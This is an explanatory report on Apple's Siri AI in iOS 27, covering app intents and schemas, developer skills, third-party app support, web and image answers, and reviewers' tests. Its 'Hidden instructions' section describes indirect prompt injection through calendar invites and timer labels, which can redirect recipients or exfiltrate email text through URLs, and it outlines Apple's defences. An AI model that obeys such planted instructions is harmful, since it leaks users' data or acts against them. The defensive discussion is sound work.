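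As with searches, users can't easily tell which apps support this. Siri might be able to summarise a message in one chat app but not forward it, while in another app it can do both.

Apple also hasn't repeated the address request in the 2026 press release or the code-along. Siri AI appears to have what it needs to handle the request, because a message entity includes its author and apps can exchange people and places in standard formats. But Kang's demonstrations changed an event in the app that was already open, or passed its guests to Mail. Saving a friend's new address is a stricter test because Siri must take a detail from a message and change a record in a different app.

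## Taking actions inside and across apps

To save an address, send a picture or book a table, Siri has to find the right message or photo, and the app has to offer an action that Siri can use.

### Intents, parameters and schemas

Developers describe each action in code as an intent. An intent names the action and lists its parameters, the information it needs. For example, sending a message requires a recipient and something to send. The intent also contains the code that performs the action, so Siri doesn't have to press buttons in the app.

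Schemas, Apple's standard templates for content, also cover common actions. The developer of a messaging app chooses the schema for sending a message and connects its fields to the app's code. Apple has already trained Siri's model on the ways people ask for that action, so the developer doesn't have to write any phrases.

The table below shows a simplified specification for "send these photos to this person", filled in for the 2024 request to send Malia the barbecue photos.

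| Part | Specification | Value for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send a message | Send a message |
| Recipient | A person (required) | Malia |
| Content | Text, photos or both | Saturday's barbecue photos |
| Check | Ask the user first if the action is risky | "Ready to send it?" |
| Result | The sent message | A message to Malia with the photos |

Apple requires developers to provide some actions together. An app that lets Siri send messages, for example, must also let it draft them, because Siri may need a draft when it asks the user to confirm. In Apple's session on UnicornChat, the app failed to build in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, because it had the schema for sending messages but no action for drafting them.

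### A request with two steps

The barbecue request needs two actions, one to find the photos and one to send them. Apple has described the parts of this process in different places, and together they suggest the following order:

1. The system orchestrator looks in the App Toolbox for suitable actions. If the phone has several messaging apps, Siri can favour the one the user normally uses with Malia, because apps can report what people do in them by hand.
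2. The model fills in the parameters. It has to run the photo search first, because the second action needs the results. It also has to match "Malia" to a contact.
3. The photos and the contact move between apps in a standard format. The receiving app checks whether it already has an entry for Malia, and its developer can let it create one if it doesn't.
4. The system estimates the risk and may ask the user to confirm.
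5. The messaging app sends the photos. An action normally has 30 seconds to finish, according to Cassinelli, in *Entity Enhancements*, so a big upload may need a special kind of intent that can run for longer.
6. The app returns the sent message, and Siri reports that it has gone.

Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026) demonstrates the later steps in a sample origami app. With a photo on the screen, the presenter told Siri to send it to Kevin and ask what colour paper he would like. Siri asked, "Ready to send it?" The presenter said yes, and Siri sent the photo and the question.

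A missing parameter is the easier problem. If the user says "Send the photos from Saturday" without naming a recipient, the schema lets Siri ask for one.

A wrong parameter is worse because every later step can still work normally. Suppose the user knows two people called Malia, and Siri wrongly picks the one who is her dentist. The app can't detect the mistake because the dentist is a valid contact, so it sends the photos and reports success. The same thing happens if the search returns photos from the wrong Saturday. If the search returns nothing, Siri should stop, but a model that doesn't check the result might still send the message with no photos attached.

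Asking for confirmation helps only if the user can notice a mistake. In the origami demonstration, Siri's spoken question named the app but not the recipient, Kevin. A user looking at the phone could presumably check the recipient and the photo, but one wearing AirPods with the phone in a pocket would have to trust that Siri had chosen both correctly.

### Testing "hundreds of new actions"

In June 2024, Apple promised hundreds of new actions in its own and other companies' apps. It hasn't published a total for iOS 27, but Apple's *App schema domains* lists the categories, or domains, that developers can use. Thirteen of them work with Siri:

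- audio, calendar, camera, clock and files
- mail, maps, messages, notes and phone
- photos, reminders, and search within apps

Another eight work only in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations. They cover books, web browsers, journals, presentations, document readers, spreadsheets, whiteboards and word processors.

The 13 Siri domains would need to average more than 15 actions each to reach even 200. That seems like a lot for the clock domain, which covers alarms and timers. But the total depends on how Apple counts. Its own apps may have actions that it doesn't offer to other developers, and sending a message in ten different apps could count as one action or ten.

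The number is therefore impossible to check, so the 2024 examples are a better test. The table shows whether another company's app could offer Siri the same kind of action through a schema.

| 2024 request | Action | Domain in iOS 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the barbecue photos to Malia | Find photos and send a message | Photos, messages |
| Play the podcast that Jamie recommended | Play audio | Audio |
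| Take a light-trails video in Pro Camera | Record a video | Camera |
| Put a meeting summary in a Superhuman draft | Create an email draft | Mail |
| Improve Stacey's photo and add it to a note | Edit a photo and a note | Photos, notes |
| Open the cicada article from the Reading List | Open a saved web page | Browser, in Shortcuts only |
| Add an address to a contact card | Edit a contact | No contacts domain |

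Apple makes Safari and Contacts, so Siri may be able to handle the last two requests without a public schema. A general action for opening items might also cover the cicada article in another browser. Apple has provided for most of the kinds of action it demonstrated, which is decent evidence that it kept the substance of the promise, but this doesn't show whether a particular app, such as Superhuman, supports them.

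The domains leave out a lot of what people do on their phones, including shopping and booking restaurants. As with content, actions that fit no schema didn't work with the new Siri when Apple released it.

Developers have two partial solutions. At the June question-and-answer session, Apple's engineers suggested letting Siri open the app's own search page for requests such as "order me a bicycle". Developers can also use App Shortcuts, which let people start an action with a set phrase. A reply in *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* put the limit at 10 actions per app. Both solutions are useful but close to what the old Siri could do.

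### Custom actions and skills

At the same session, a developer asked why Apple had chosen fixed schemas when assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can follow skills, which are written instructions for a task. Apple's engineers said that with fixed schemas, Siri would behave the same way in every messaging app, and Apple could build in safety checks for actions such as sending money and add new languages without work from developers.

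Less than five months later, Apple added skills anyway, releasing a developer preview with the beta of iOS 27.3 on 3 November 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes the announcement and developers' reactions. Any app can now offer Siri custom actions, such as checking a delivery or placing an order. Siri can also find any item in the Spotlight semantic index, even if it fits no schema. That should help the developer of the campus app, whose building entrances Siri had ignored.

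A skill is a text file in which the developer explains how to combine several actions. A restaurant app's skill might have Siri check the available times and ask how many people are coming before it books. Federico Viticci of MacStories examined the beta's code and found that Siri starts with only the skills' names and descriptions and loads the full instructions when it needs them, which saves space in the prompt. Apple included three skills of its own, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes.

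The preview also reduces the need to name an app. If someone has a ride in progress and says "change the ride address", Siri can infer which app they mean.

Developers were mostly delighted. Greg Pierce wrote that he hadn't expected anything like this until the next WWDC. But Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers could only test the new actions internally, and that App Store submissions would open in spring. In December 2026, the schemas still set most of the limits on what Siri AI could do in the apps people already had on their phones.

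### Which apps have joined

Apple began testing the revamped Siri with third-party apps well before it released Siri AI. According to an August 2025 Bloomberg report, relayed in MacRumors' *Apple Testing Revamped Siri With Apps Like Uber and YouTube* (2025), the tests included Uber, AllTrails, Threads, Temu, Amazon, YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and a few games.

A year later, the results were disappointing. The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple’s new Siri AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from September, described how some major apps worked with the beta:

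| App | What Siri AI could do |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Could not find messages, because it had no access to the app |
| Gmail | No support for Siri AI |
| Amazon | Opened the app and searched for paper towels, but did not order them |
| Uber and Lyft | Could still call a ride, using actions built for the earlier Siri |

Actions built for the earlier Siri generally still work, so people may be able to send a WhatsApp message by voice even though Siri can't search WhatsApp messages. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, thought mixed support was the worst outcome, because people who don't know what an assistant can do end up not using it.

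There were some signs of progress. Cult of Mac reported that in the third beta of iOS 27, Siri AI could get live information such as the battery level from a couple of electric-car apps. Line, the messaging app from Apple's keynote, is another example. But Siri would be much more useful to most people if it worked with Gmail and WhatsApp.

Google, Meta and Amazon all have their own assistants, and an app that works well with Siri gives people less reason to use those assistants. Google already lets people search Gmail by asking Gemini. Google and Meta declined to comment on their plans, and Amazon did not immediately respond.

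Smaller companies have reasons to hesitate too. If Siri orders the pizza, the customer may never open the pizza company's app, where it could have shown an offer or sold a subscription. Eric Seufert, who writes about mobile advertising, expected developers to ask how much this would weaken their relationship with customers. Before WWDC 2026, Gadget Hacks' *Apple Siri App Integration iOS 27 Faces Developer Fee Uncertainty* relayed a Bloomberg report that some of the largest app companies were holding back because Apple hadn't ruled out charging for the integration later.

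The November preview should help shops, restaurants and other apps that fit no schema by removing a technical obstacle, but it does much less to address the commercial one. Mail and messages have had schemas since the start of iOS 27, so a lack of suitable tools doesn't explain why Gmail and WhatsApp were missing in September.

### Assistants that operate the app's screen

An assistant can also use an app the way a person does, by looking at the screen, tapping buttons and typing. Google's Gemini does this on some Android phones with a feature called task automation, which can operate a ride-hailing or food-delivery app. Google also offers developers AppFunctions, a framework similar to App Intents.

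The main advantage of operating the screen is that the app's developer doesn't have to build anything. An assistant that could tap through Amazon's app might put the paper towels in the basket even if Amazon had never written an action for it. Amazon could still try to block that assistant, but with Apple's method it can prevent this just by not writing the action.

Operating an app through its screens is slower and less reliable than using an intent. To order a ride, the assistant may need to interpret five or six screens in turn, and a redesigned menu or an unexpected pop-up can cause it to make mistakes. With an intent, Siri passes the destination directly to the app's code, so the developer can move buttons without breaking the action.

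Safety is also harder to ensure when an assistant taps buttons instead of calling actions. When Siri calls an action that deletes photos, the system can identify it as destructive in advance. An assistant that taps buttons has to infer the consequences from the label, and "Continue" could lead to the next page or a payment. It also reads everything else on the screen, including reviews and advertisements written by strangers.

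Apple itself uses this method in one place, the Passwords app. In the 2026 keynote, Apple showed the app navigating websites in Safari, signing in and replacing weak passwords. Websites don't have app intents, so Apple had little choice. But it limited the feature to one task and to eligible accounts, which makes it much easier to test than an assistant that can operate any app.

For actions that both methods support, Apple's is probably better. But its limited coverage is a serious weakness while several of the world's most popular apps don't support it.

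### Hidden instructions

Indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows a command that a stranger has hidden in a message or email, is most dangerous when the assistant can act. The attack may just produce a bad summary if the assistant can only summarise email, but it could do real damage if the assistant can also send messages and delete files.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 session for developers, uses an imaginary social network for tea drinkers as its example. A user asks the app to organise a tea party, and the app gives the model the user's calendar. One event contains an instruction to delete the user's data. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, so the attacker doesn't need physical access to the phone.

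Apple describes two kinds of damage. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a parameter, such as the recipient, so a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, when the user asks for a summary of an email, the model opens a malicious web page with the email's text added to the URL.

Because of this danger, Willison suspected that security had contributed to the delay. On 8 March 2025, the day after Apple's announcement, he said that the new Siri's mix of private data, actions and messages from strangers was the worst possible combination for these attacks. He had written about the danger in November 2023 and thought nothing had improved since.

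The hypothesis is reasonable, but the unreliability Apple gave as its reason was bad enough to explain the delay by itself. Apple could have been worried about both. It now cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" in its training for developers, so it takes the risk seriously, but that is weak evidence about its reasons in 2025.

Apple's main safeguard is to ask the user before a risky action. Each schema includes information about possible side effects, such as deleting something or sending data off the device. Before an action runs, the system uses this information and the current situation to decide whether to ask. The decision can also depend on ownership, so Siri might delete a user's own calendar event without asking but check first if other people share it.

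Some seemingly harmless actions, such as setting a timer, carry risks. A timer can have a label, which the model writes, and an attacker could trick the model into putting an instruction in it. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, the model reads the instruction, and the attack starts again in a new conversation. Apple therefore doesn't fully exempt timers from confirmation.

The second safeguard protects a locked phone. Siri works without unlocking the phone, so a thief could try to use it. For each schema, Apple sets a default for whether the user must unlock the phone first. Developers can make the rule stricter but not weaker. According to a reply in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, on Apple's forum, developers can also configure confirmations for certain situations.

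Apple also recommends two protections for the text that goes into the model. One is removing sensitive details, since the model can't leak what it never receives. The other is spotlighting (unrelated to Spotlight search), which puts tags around untrusted text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. A clever attacker may still get past the tags. Apple said it had used some of these methods in Siri AI but didn't say which.

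It also acknowledged that researchers haven't solved the problem, so the realistic aim is to reduce the risk. Confirmation is the strongest of these protections because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack, but the user has to check each request. People who approve ten messages a day will soon say yes without looking, and could then easily miss a changed recipient.

Apple said in June that an action gets its risk information from its schema, but a restaurant app's custom booking action has no schema. Apple will need another way to decide when Siri should ask before spending the user's money. Skills also add instructions from the app's developer that the model is supposed to follow, so a careless or dishonest developer could cause trouble without hiding anything in an email.

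## Answering from the web and from images

Many of Siri AI's actions depend on app developers, but it can answer questions about the wider world without help from any other app. For example, someone can ask about the next eclipse, or photograph a plant and ask for its name. Answering from the web and about images also goes further beyond the 2024 preview than Siri AI's other abilities do.

### Siri's own answers

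The old Siri could answer general questions on only a limited set of subjects. For many others, it just showed a list of web links, as pogueman complained. The ChatGPT integration filled some of the gaps, and users could ask for ChatGPT themselves without waiting for Siri to suggest it (MacRumors, *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri*, 2026).

Siri AI searches the web and writes the answer itself. Tom's Guide's *I saw the new Siri AI in action at WWDC* describes a rehearsed iPad demonstration where someone typed "Who are the top golfers in the PGA right now" into the search box. The box also opens apps, so it has to infer what the user wants. For this query it offered "Ask Siri", and Siri answered with citations that the user could tap.

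Apple has published little about how its World Knowledge Service chooses these sources. The process is probably similar to the search for Robin's film, but it searches the web instead of the user's messages. Without the search, the model would have only what it learned in training, which might include last year's golf rankings.

Some questions need the web much more than others. The examples below come from a MacRumors list, and the last column gives the mistakes that seem most likely.

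| Question | What Siri needs | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "What's a 15% tip on $84?" | Arithmetic ($12.60) | Very few |
| "What's a good substitute for buttermilk?" | Cooking knowledge that rarely changes | Advice from a poor recipe site |
| "What are the hours for the closest Ace Hardware?" | The user's location and an up-to-date listing | Normal hours given on a public holiday |
| "What's the Hurricanes score?" | Live data and the right team | An old score, or another team called the Hurricanes |
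| "Help me plan a 5-day trip to Lisbon" | Many sources and some judgement | A museum that has closed, or tips from a page that sells tours |

Outdated answers are a typical problem because an old page can match a question as well as a new one. A popular article about last year's festival may even rank above this year's announcement. In July, for example, the beta named a two-year-old EP as a singer's latest single.

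Weak sources are harder to spot. In another demonstration at Tom's Guide's session, someone asked Siri for national parks to visit with a family in July that were not too hot or crowded, and its suggestions included North Cascades in Washington. Temperatures and visitor numbers are easy to check, but whether a park is good for a family is a matter of opinion, possibly that of a blogger who has never been there.

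Citations help only if people open them, and even then the page may be wrong or the model may have misread it. Pogueman warned that Siri could make up answers and wrote that Google estimates 15% of Gemini's answers are wrong. He gave no source for the estimate, and Siri AI uses different models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Siri is wrong.

### Conversations and the Siri app

Users can swipe down on an answer to type another question or add a picture or document. In one Mac demonstration, someone asked, "What's the best Hawaiian Island for a young family", and then, "Which is best for sea turtles". The second question doesn't mention Hawaii or islands, so Siri has to get both from the first. It should probably also take the young children into account, since a beach with plenty of turtles but dangerous currents would be unsuitable for them.

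The Siri app saves longer conversations. According to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, users can search these conversations, pin or rename them, and view them as a list or a grid of cards. Short commands such as "set a timer" don't appear there. On a Mac, the app shows the history on the left and the current conversation on the right. An Apple Watch may suggest continuing a recent conversation.

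Users can keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever. iPhone Life's *Siri App* warns that the app doesn't ask for confirmation before deleting a conversation and has no folder for recently deleted ones.

The app also saves questions about images, according to MacRumors' *Here's What's New With Visual Intelligence in iOS 27*. This helps someone who wants to read more about a building after a walk. But people also photograph letters, bills and their children's homework, and may not expect those pictures to stay in a chat history.

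At first, the history was mainly for the user to look through. Since iOS 27.2, which Apple released on 26 October 2026, Siri can use it too. MacRumors gives the example of asking about a restaurant that Siri recommended earlier. That saves a search, but the earlier answer may be out of date, so Siri should check that the restaurant is still open.

### What remains of the ChatGPT link

ChatGPT used to be Siri's fallback for difficult questions. In iOS 27 it is mostly an alternative that users choose themselves. In *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, Mendes wrote that people testing the beta could press and hold the text field in the Siri app, tap "Ask…" and pick either assistant.

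Siri and ChatGPT don't share a conversation. Someone planning a Lisbon trip with Siri has to explain it again after switching to ChatGPT. In the beta, closing and reopening the app switched it back to Siri, and Mendes couldn't tell whether this was a bug. He found no way to make ChatGPT the default.

There are still reasons to switch. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, written in July about the beta, judged Apple's models weaker than the one OpenAI then gave its free users, but also argued that casual users might stop opening ChatGPT because Siri is available everywhere on the phone and its answers are good enough. That seems plausible for questions like the buttermilk one, where a better model adds very little.

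Apple said in 2024 that it wanted to add other chatbots, such as Gemini, but 9to5Mac noted that it never did. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported a plan to let Siri send questions to any of several chatbot apps on the user's phone, including Claude and Gemini. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri and then refused* reported that the iOS 27 beta contained code for this, although Apple hadn't mentioned it in the keynote. The article suggested three likely reasons for the omission: Apple's dispute with the EU, a threatened lawsuit involving OpenAI, and a wish to let Siri AI stand on its own first. The last is the most plausible, because Apple had spent two years rebuilding Siri and had little reason to offer alternatives to it in the same keynote.

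### Visual Intelligence from 2024 to 2026

Apple introduced Visual Intelligence with the iPhone 16 in late 2024. Users held down the Camera Control, a button on the side of the phone, and pointed the camera at something. Early versions could identify a plant or landmark, show a shop's opening hours, translate a sign, or copy an event from a flyer into the calendar. They relied on Google to find similar pictures and on ChatGPT for complex questions. In 2025, iOS 26 extended the feature to whatever was on the iPhone's screen, according to Popular Science's *How to use Visual Intelligence on your iPhone with iOS 26*.

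In 2026, Apple made the feature easier to find and brought it to more devices.

| Device | How to start | What the user can ask about |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Choose Siri mode in the Camera app, or hold down the Camera Control | Whatever is in front of the camera |
| iPad | Take a screenshot, or swipe up from the lower left corner with an Apple Pencil | An item on the screen, which the user taps or circles |
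| Mac | Press Command-Shift-Space | A selected part of the display |
| Vision Pro | Look at something and ask | App windows and physical objects |

Siri mode is also coming to the iPad's camera. Voorhees tried it in November in a beta of iPadOS 27.3 (*Visual Intelligence Is Coming to the iPad’s Camera App*, 2026). The shutter button turns into a Siri icon, and tapping it makes Siri describe the scene. The user can then circle one object to search for it on Google or Amazon.

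With the Siri mode in the iOS 27 camera app, Siri can answer questions about a picture that the older version would have passed to ChatGPT. In Tom's Guide's demonstration, Siri was shown an iPhone photo of two books and asked which one someone who loved *Hyperion* should read first. It recommended one. Asked whether either had become a film, it said that *Wool* was the basis for the television series *Silo*. Before WWDC, AppleInsider's *Visual Intelligence to be added to iOS 27 camera app* described the rumoured mode as more of a slight rebranding than a big step, which was fair for the button but missed the change in what happens after the user takes a picture.

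The older version of Visual Intelligence, which works without Siri AI, still exists. Apple's iOS 27 guide has separate instructions for it, and its users can still send a picture to ChatGPT if they turn on the ChatGPT extension.

Siri mode works from a photo, so the user has to tap the shutter and wait. Tom's Guide considered it less capable than Gemini Live, Google's feature for talking aloud about what the camera shows. The difference matters most when the subject keeps changing, such as a bookcase being assembled.

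### Splitting a bill and reading a poster

One of the new camera actions splits a restaurant bill. It works only in the US because it uses Apple Cash, Apple's service for sending money between people. The accounts by pogueman and MacRumors suggest roughly these steps:

1. The user opens the Camera app, swipes to Siri mode and photographs the bill.
2. Siri recognises that it is a bill and offers to split it.
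3. Siri reads the items and prices. It has to separate them from the subtotal, the tax and the total, which are also lines of text ending in a number.
4. The user taps the items that each person had.
5. Siri works out what everyone owes.
6. The user requests money from the others or, if someone else paid, sends them a share.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo had dishes costing $18, $16 and $14 and shared a $12 starter. Their subtotal is $60, and a $4.80 tax and $12 tip bring the total to $76.80, or 1.28 times the subtotal. Apple hasn't explained how it divides tax and tips, but the usual fair method is to multiply each person's food cost by the same number, here 1.28.

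| Person | Food, including a third of the starter | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $22 | $28.16 |
| Ben | $20 | $25.60 |
| Cleo | $18 | $23.04 |

An equal split would be $25.60 each, so Cleo saves $2.56 and Ana pays that much more.

Bills are a good task for this kind of software because the printed subtotal can reveal a misread price. If Siri reads Ana's $18 as $13, the items add up to $55, which doesn't match the subtotal. But if the user assigns Ben's burger to Cleo, the items still add up to the subtotal, and only Cleo is likely to notice the mistake.

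Posters have no such check. Adding a single event from a poster is an old feature, but PhoneArena pointed out that adding many at once is new. In a Mac demonstration at Tom's Guide's session, pressing Command-Shift-Space with a match schedule on the screen brought up an Add to Calendar button that could add every match. The user could also tell Siri to add only the home games.

A festival poster is harder to read than that schedule. It may print the date once at the top, without a year, and list the bands in columns by stage. Siri has to match each band with the right time, and a set at 12:30 am on "Saturday night" belongs on Sunday in the calendar. A date written "7/8" means 8 July in the US and 7 August in Britain. Adding twenty events at once saves typing, but people are less likely to check all twenty entries than to check a single one.

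### When Siri misidentifies something

Image recognition is most reliable for distinctive objects. Voorhees found that Visual Intelligence worked really well for recognisable products. MacStories had similar success during the July beta with a ship moored outside a restaurant in Gaeta, Italy. Siri correctly identified it as the *Palinuro*, a three-masted training ship of the Italian Navy, and later answered questions about its history in the Siri app.

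Look-alikes are the obvious weakness of answering from images. One of MacRumors' sample questions for Siri is about the difference between pine warblers and goldfinches. Both birds are small and often yellow, so a blurry photo of one could easily pass for the other. Places can be just as confusing, since one sandy beach looks much like another.

A misidentification can also make a good web search useless. If Siri mistakes a warbler for a goldfinch, it may find excellent pages about goldfinches and cite them correctly, but its facts would be about the wrong bird. The citations would make the answer look more reliable than it is, so the user has to compare the picture on the cited page with the bird they saw.

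Some questions can't be answered from a photo alone. Apple advertises nutritional insights about a plate of food. MacRumors' *iPhone Camera App Gets New Mode in iOS 27* (2026) reported that Siri could give the number of calories, but the site's guide to Visual Intelligence states that Siri doesn't give specific calories and only describes what is good or bad about the food. The guide's more modest description is easier to defend because, as a reader commented under it, a picture can't show how much salt or fat is in a meal, or whether someone added sugar.

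MacRumors also lists checking ingredients for allergens and interpreting confusing parking signs, where a mistake can do more harm than misidentifying a bird. If a fold in the packet hides the word "peanut", Siri can't read it, and a confident answer that the food contains no nuts would be dangerous. It is safer for anyone with a serious allergy to read the whole label.

### The backpack and the flight

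Apple's carry-on example combines image understanding, personal context and the web. In the version pogueman describes, a user takes a screenshot of a backpack and asks, "Will this work as a carryon for my flight next month?" With Siri's 2024 link to ChatGPT, ChatGPT might have identified the bag, but it had no access to the user's email, so the user would have had to look up the airline and type it in.

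Apple hasn't published the steps Siri takes, but a careful answer requires all of these:

1. **Identify the bag.** Siri needs the exact model, because a picture of a bag on a white background gives almost no idea of its size.
2. **Find the flight.** "My flight next month" means a search of the user's email or calendar. The booking should give the airline and the type of ticket.
3. **Look up two facts on the web.** These are the bag's measurements, preferably from its maker, and the airline's current limits for that ticket.
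4. **Compare them.** The bag fits if its longest side is within the longest limit, and so on for the other two sides.

Suppose the maker lists the bag as 50 × 32 × 18 cm and the airline allows 55 × 40 × 20 cm. The bag fits, but with only 2 cm to spare in depth, and a full backpack bulges. "Yes, if you don't overpack it" would be a better answer than "yes".

The answer could go wrong at every step. Many backpacks come in two sizes that look identical in a photo. The booking may involve two airlines with different rules, or a cheap ticket that allows only a small bag under the seat. If the limit for that bag is 40 × 30 × 15 cm, the same backpack is too big in every dimension. If the airline has recently reduced its allowance, the web search might also return the old rules.

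But this question is also easier to get right than it looks. An ordinary small backpack is within most airlines' cabin bag limits, so Siri could pick the wrong airline, or even the wrong flight, and still be right. Siri's answer about the Iceland flight in Apple's keynote showed that it could combine the three abilities, but a bulky hiking pack and a budget airline's cheapest ticket would have been a much harder test. For a bag like that, the user needs the bag's size, the airline and the limit Siri used as well as a yes or no, so they can check the answer with a tape measure before leaving for the airport.

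## How the abilities performed in hands-on tests

Reviewers have been testing Siri AI since June 2026, first in Apple's betas and, since September, in the released version. They have mostly found it good at retrieving facts from their messages, email and photos. It has been less dependable at carrying out actions, even in Apple's own apps.

Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) is the most direct check on the June keynote, because the reviewer repeated three of the keynote's demonstrations with personal questions. In Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), Nick Heer gave the new Siri the requests from the original 2010 demonstration, which took place before Apple bought Siri. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* and Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026) describe longer periods of everyday use.

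David Pogue, a technology writer who posts as pogueman, ran the biggest test, trying 125 requests on iOS 27 in the week of its release (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). He then published a log of one busy day, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026). At the end of October, podfeet published notes on several weeks with the released version, *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026).

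| Reviewer | Published | Software | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cult of Mac | 17 June 2026 | First developer beta | A week of use, including three keynote demonstrations |
| Pixel Envy | June 2026 | First developer beta | Five requests from 2010, some with follow-ups |
| Tom's Guide | 20 June 2026 | Developer beta | A week on an iPhone 17 Pro, compared with Gemini |
| Gizmodo | July 2026 | Developer betas | Just over a month on an iPhone Air |
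| Pogue | September 2026 | Released version | 125 requests, then a one-day log |
| podfeet | 30 October 2026 | Released version | Notes on successes and failures in daily use |

### Finding personal details

Some of the best results came from questions reviewers needed answered anyway. Cult of Mac's reviewer saw a post about a *Doctor Who* book and asked Siri whether they had already preordered it. Siri showed the confirmation email from the previous November. Before a group breakfast, the reviewer asked what they had promised to make. Siri found the group chat message promising chocolate chip banana pancakes and a hash brown casserole, and then found the casserole recipe the group had agreed on.

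podfeet was recording a video about Blip, an app that accepts donations, and vaguely remembered having given money. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a reminder to donate, ticked off four days after the email. Asked about an Apple order, it gave the collection date and time and linked to the email. When podfeet phoned a Las Vegas hotel to change a booking, the confirmation number appeared on the call screen before anyone answered. This is the Phone app feature that Apple had shown in its keynote.

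In Austin, Texas, Pogue asked Siri for the name of the barbecue restaurant he had visited on his last trip. Siri named Terry Black's based on his photos, and he later found the picture. Siri also told him what job a man he was about to meet had once held at CNN. The man had mentioned it in an email two weeks earlier.

Siri AI had mixed results with questions about people. Gizmodo's reviewer had never told it who their girlfriend was, but it used notes and old messages to say what food she liked and that she disliked salad. It can evidently infer some relationships, but not reliably. When the reviewer asked for group photos, it mistook the girlfriend for a sister a few times. When the reviewer asked for photos with their sisters, it named both sisters but showed a blank space instead of the pictures.

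Pogue had similar trouble when he asked for the photo of himself with Tim Cook. Siri couldn't find it, apparently because he had never labelled Cook's face in his photo library. It easily found photos of him at Apple Park, where the picture was taken.

Siri made its worst error when Cult of Mac's reviewer asked how many computers were in a spreadsheet of old computers. It said two, when the answer was 49, and named two that the reviewer no longer owned. Siri also correctly said that the reviewer had made a strawberry jello pretzel salad for a party, but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month.

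In most of the successful tests, the answer was stated clearly in a single message or email. The failed tests required more, such as counting something or identifying a date or a face. Anyone who asks Siri how much they spent on a trip or how many people replied to an invitation should probably check the answer.

### Using what is on the screen

Reviewers tested onscreen awareness less thoroughly. A Tom's Guide reviewer had Siri create calendar events from open emails, and it copied the relevant details into each event. This worked in both Gmail and Apple's Mail, although Gmail had not adopted Siri AI. Siri can read the visible text in any app, which would be enough for this task.

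The same reviewer was less impressed by a suggestion in Messages to create a reminder. Tapping it opened an empty reminder, and the reviewer had to type in details that were already in the conversation.

Pogue had the clearest success. After a waiter took a photo of him and his wife, Pogue said, "Send this to Nicki," and Siri sent it. Siri had to connect "this" with the photo and "Nicki" with the right contact. Earlier that day, Pogue had corrected a dictated message by telling Siri to change "except" to "accept".

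Cult of Mac's reviewer repeated Apple's shed-quote demonstration on a Mac, replacing the three quotes with two mid-1980s brochures for the Macintosh Plus and the Apple IIGS. Siri compared the computers in a table. It then found an email exchange with a reader from more than a year earlier about failing capacitors, explained each model's faults, and drafted an email to the reader. This matches the keynote well, in which Siri connected the quotes with an electrical problem that Luke had mentioned.

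### Carrying out actions

Siri AI is clearly better than the old Siri at simple commands that build on each other. Techlicious compared the two for a couple of weeks in July. The reviewer asked Siri AI to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked which other alarms were set for around that time. Siri AI listed alarms for 7:33 and 7:36, and turned on both when the reviewer said "turn those on as well."

Cult of Mac's reviewer asked Siri about a Phoebe Bridgers concert in Detroit. Siri found the concert, explained how to get tickets, and set a reminder for the ticket lottery. It also distinguished the artist's presale from the general one. It then played one of her new singles, but this took longer than the reviewer expected.

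Apple's list of actions includes rotating a photo to the left. When Gizmodo's reviewer asked Siri to do this, it opened the crop tool and said the reviewer could rotate the photo. Asked to show how much storage was left on the phone, Siri gave directions through the Settings menus instead of the number. Both tasks take a few taps by hand, so explaining the taps saves very little time.

Siri often completed most of a request with several steps. The same reviewer asked Siri to find things their father liked and draft an email suggesting one to their mother for Father's Day. Siri found that the reviewer had considered buying AirPods and wrote the email, but missed that it should go to their mother. Cult of Mac's reviewer planned a baseball-themed meal and had Siri put the ingredients in a shopping list. The list had no quantities, and for the chili it included ground beef but no beans, onions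 or tomato sauce.

Siri had more trouble with other companies' apps. The Tom's Guide reviewer had used Gemini on a Samsung phone to order a coffee and a donut through the delivery app DoorDash, which took one spoken request and more than two minutes. Siri couldn't place the same order on the iPhone. It also failed to put a photographed car against a beach background, or to turn a PDF of a car's price sticker into an infographic.

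Heer also tried a request from the 2010 demonstration, for a table for two at an Italian restaurant in San Jose. Pixel Envy reports that, on repeated attempts, Siri sometimes said it couldn't book a table and suggested adding the dinner to the calendar or calling the restaurant. At other times it added the dinner to the calendar without being asked and offered to call. The second outcome is arguably worse, because the calendar entry could mislead someone who forgets that the table was never booked.

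The other 2010 requests went better. Siri found a romantic Italian restaurant near Heer's office, which the previous version had never managed to do for him. It also gave him directions home in response to "Take me drunk I'm home". Heer judged its performance almost as good as the demonstration 16 years earlier.

### Delays and inconsistent results

The released version still had some of these problems in the autumn. On walks, podfeet often asks Siri to set a reminder for arriving home. This usually works, but Siri sometimes requires the phone to be unlocked first, and podfeet could find no pattern. Siri also sent most messages through the Telegram app as asked, but had lately begun to reply that it couldn't "send a Telegram", and podfeet wondered whether it was interpreting the word as the old kind of telegram.

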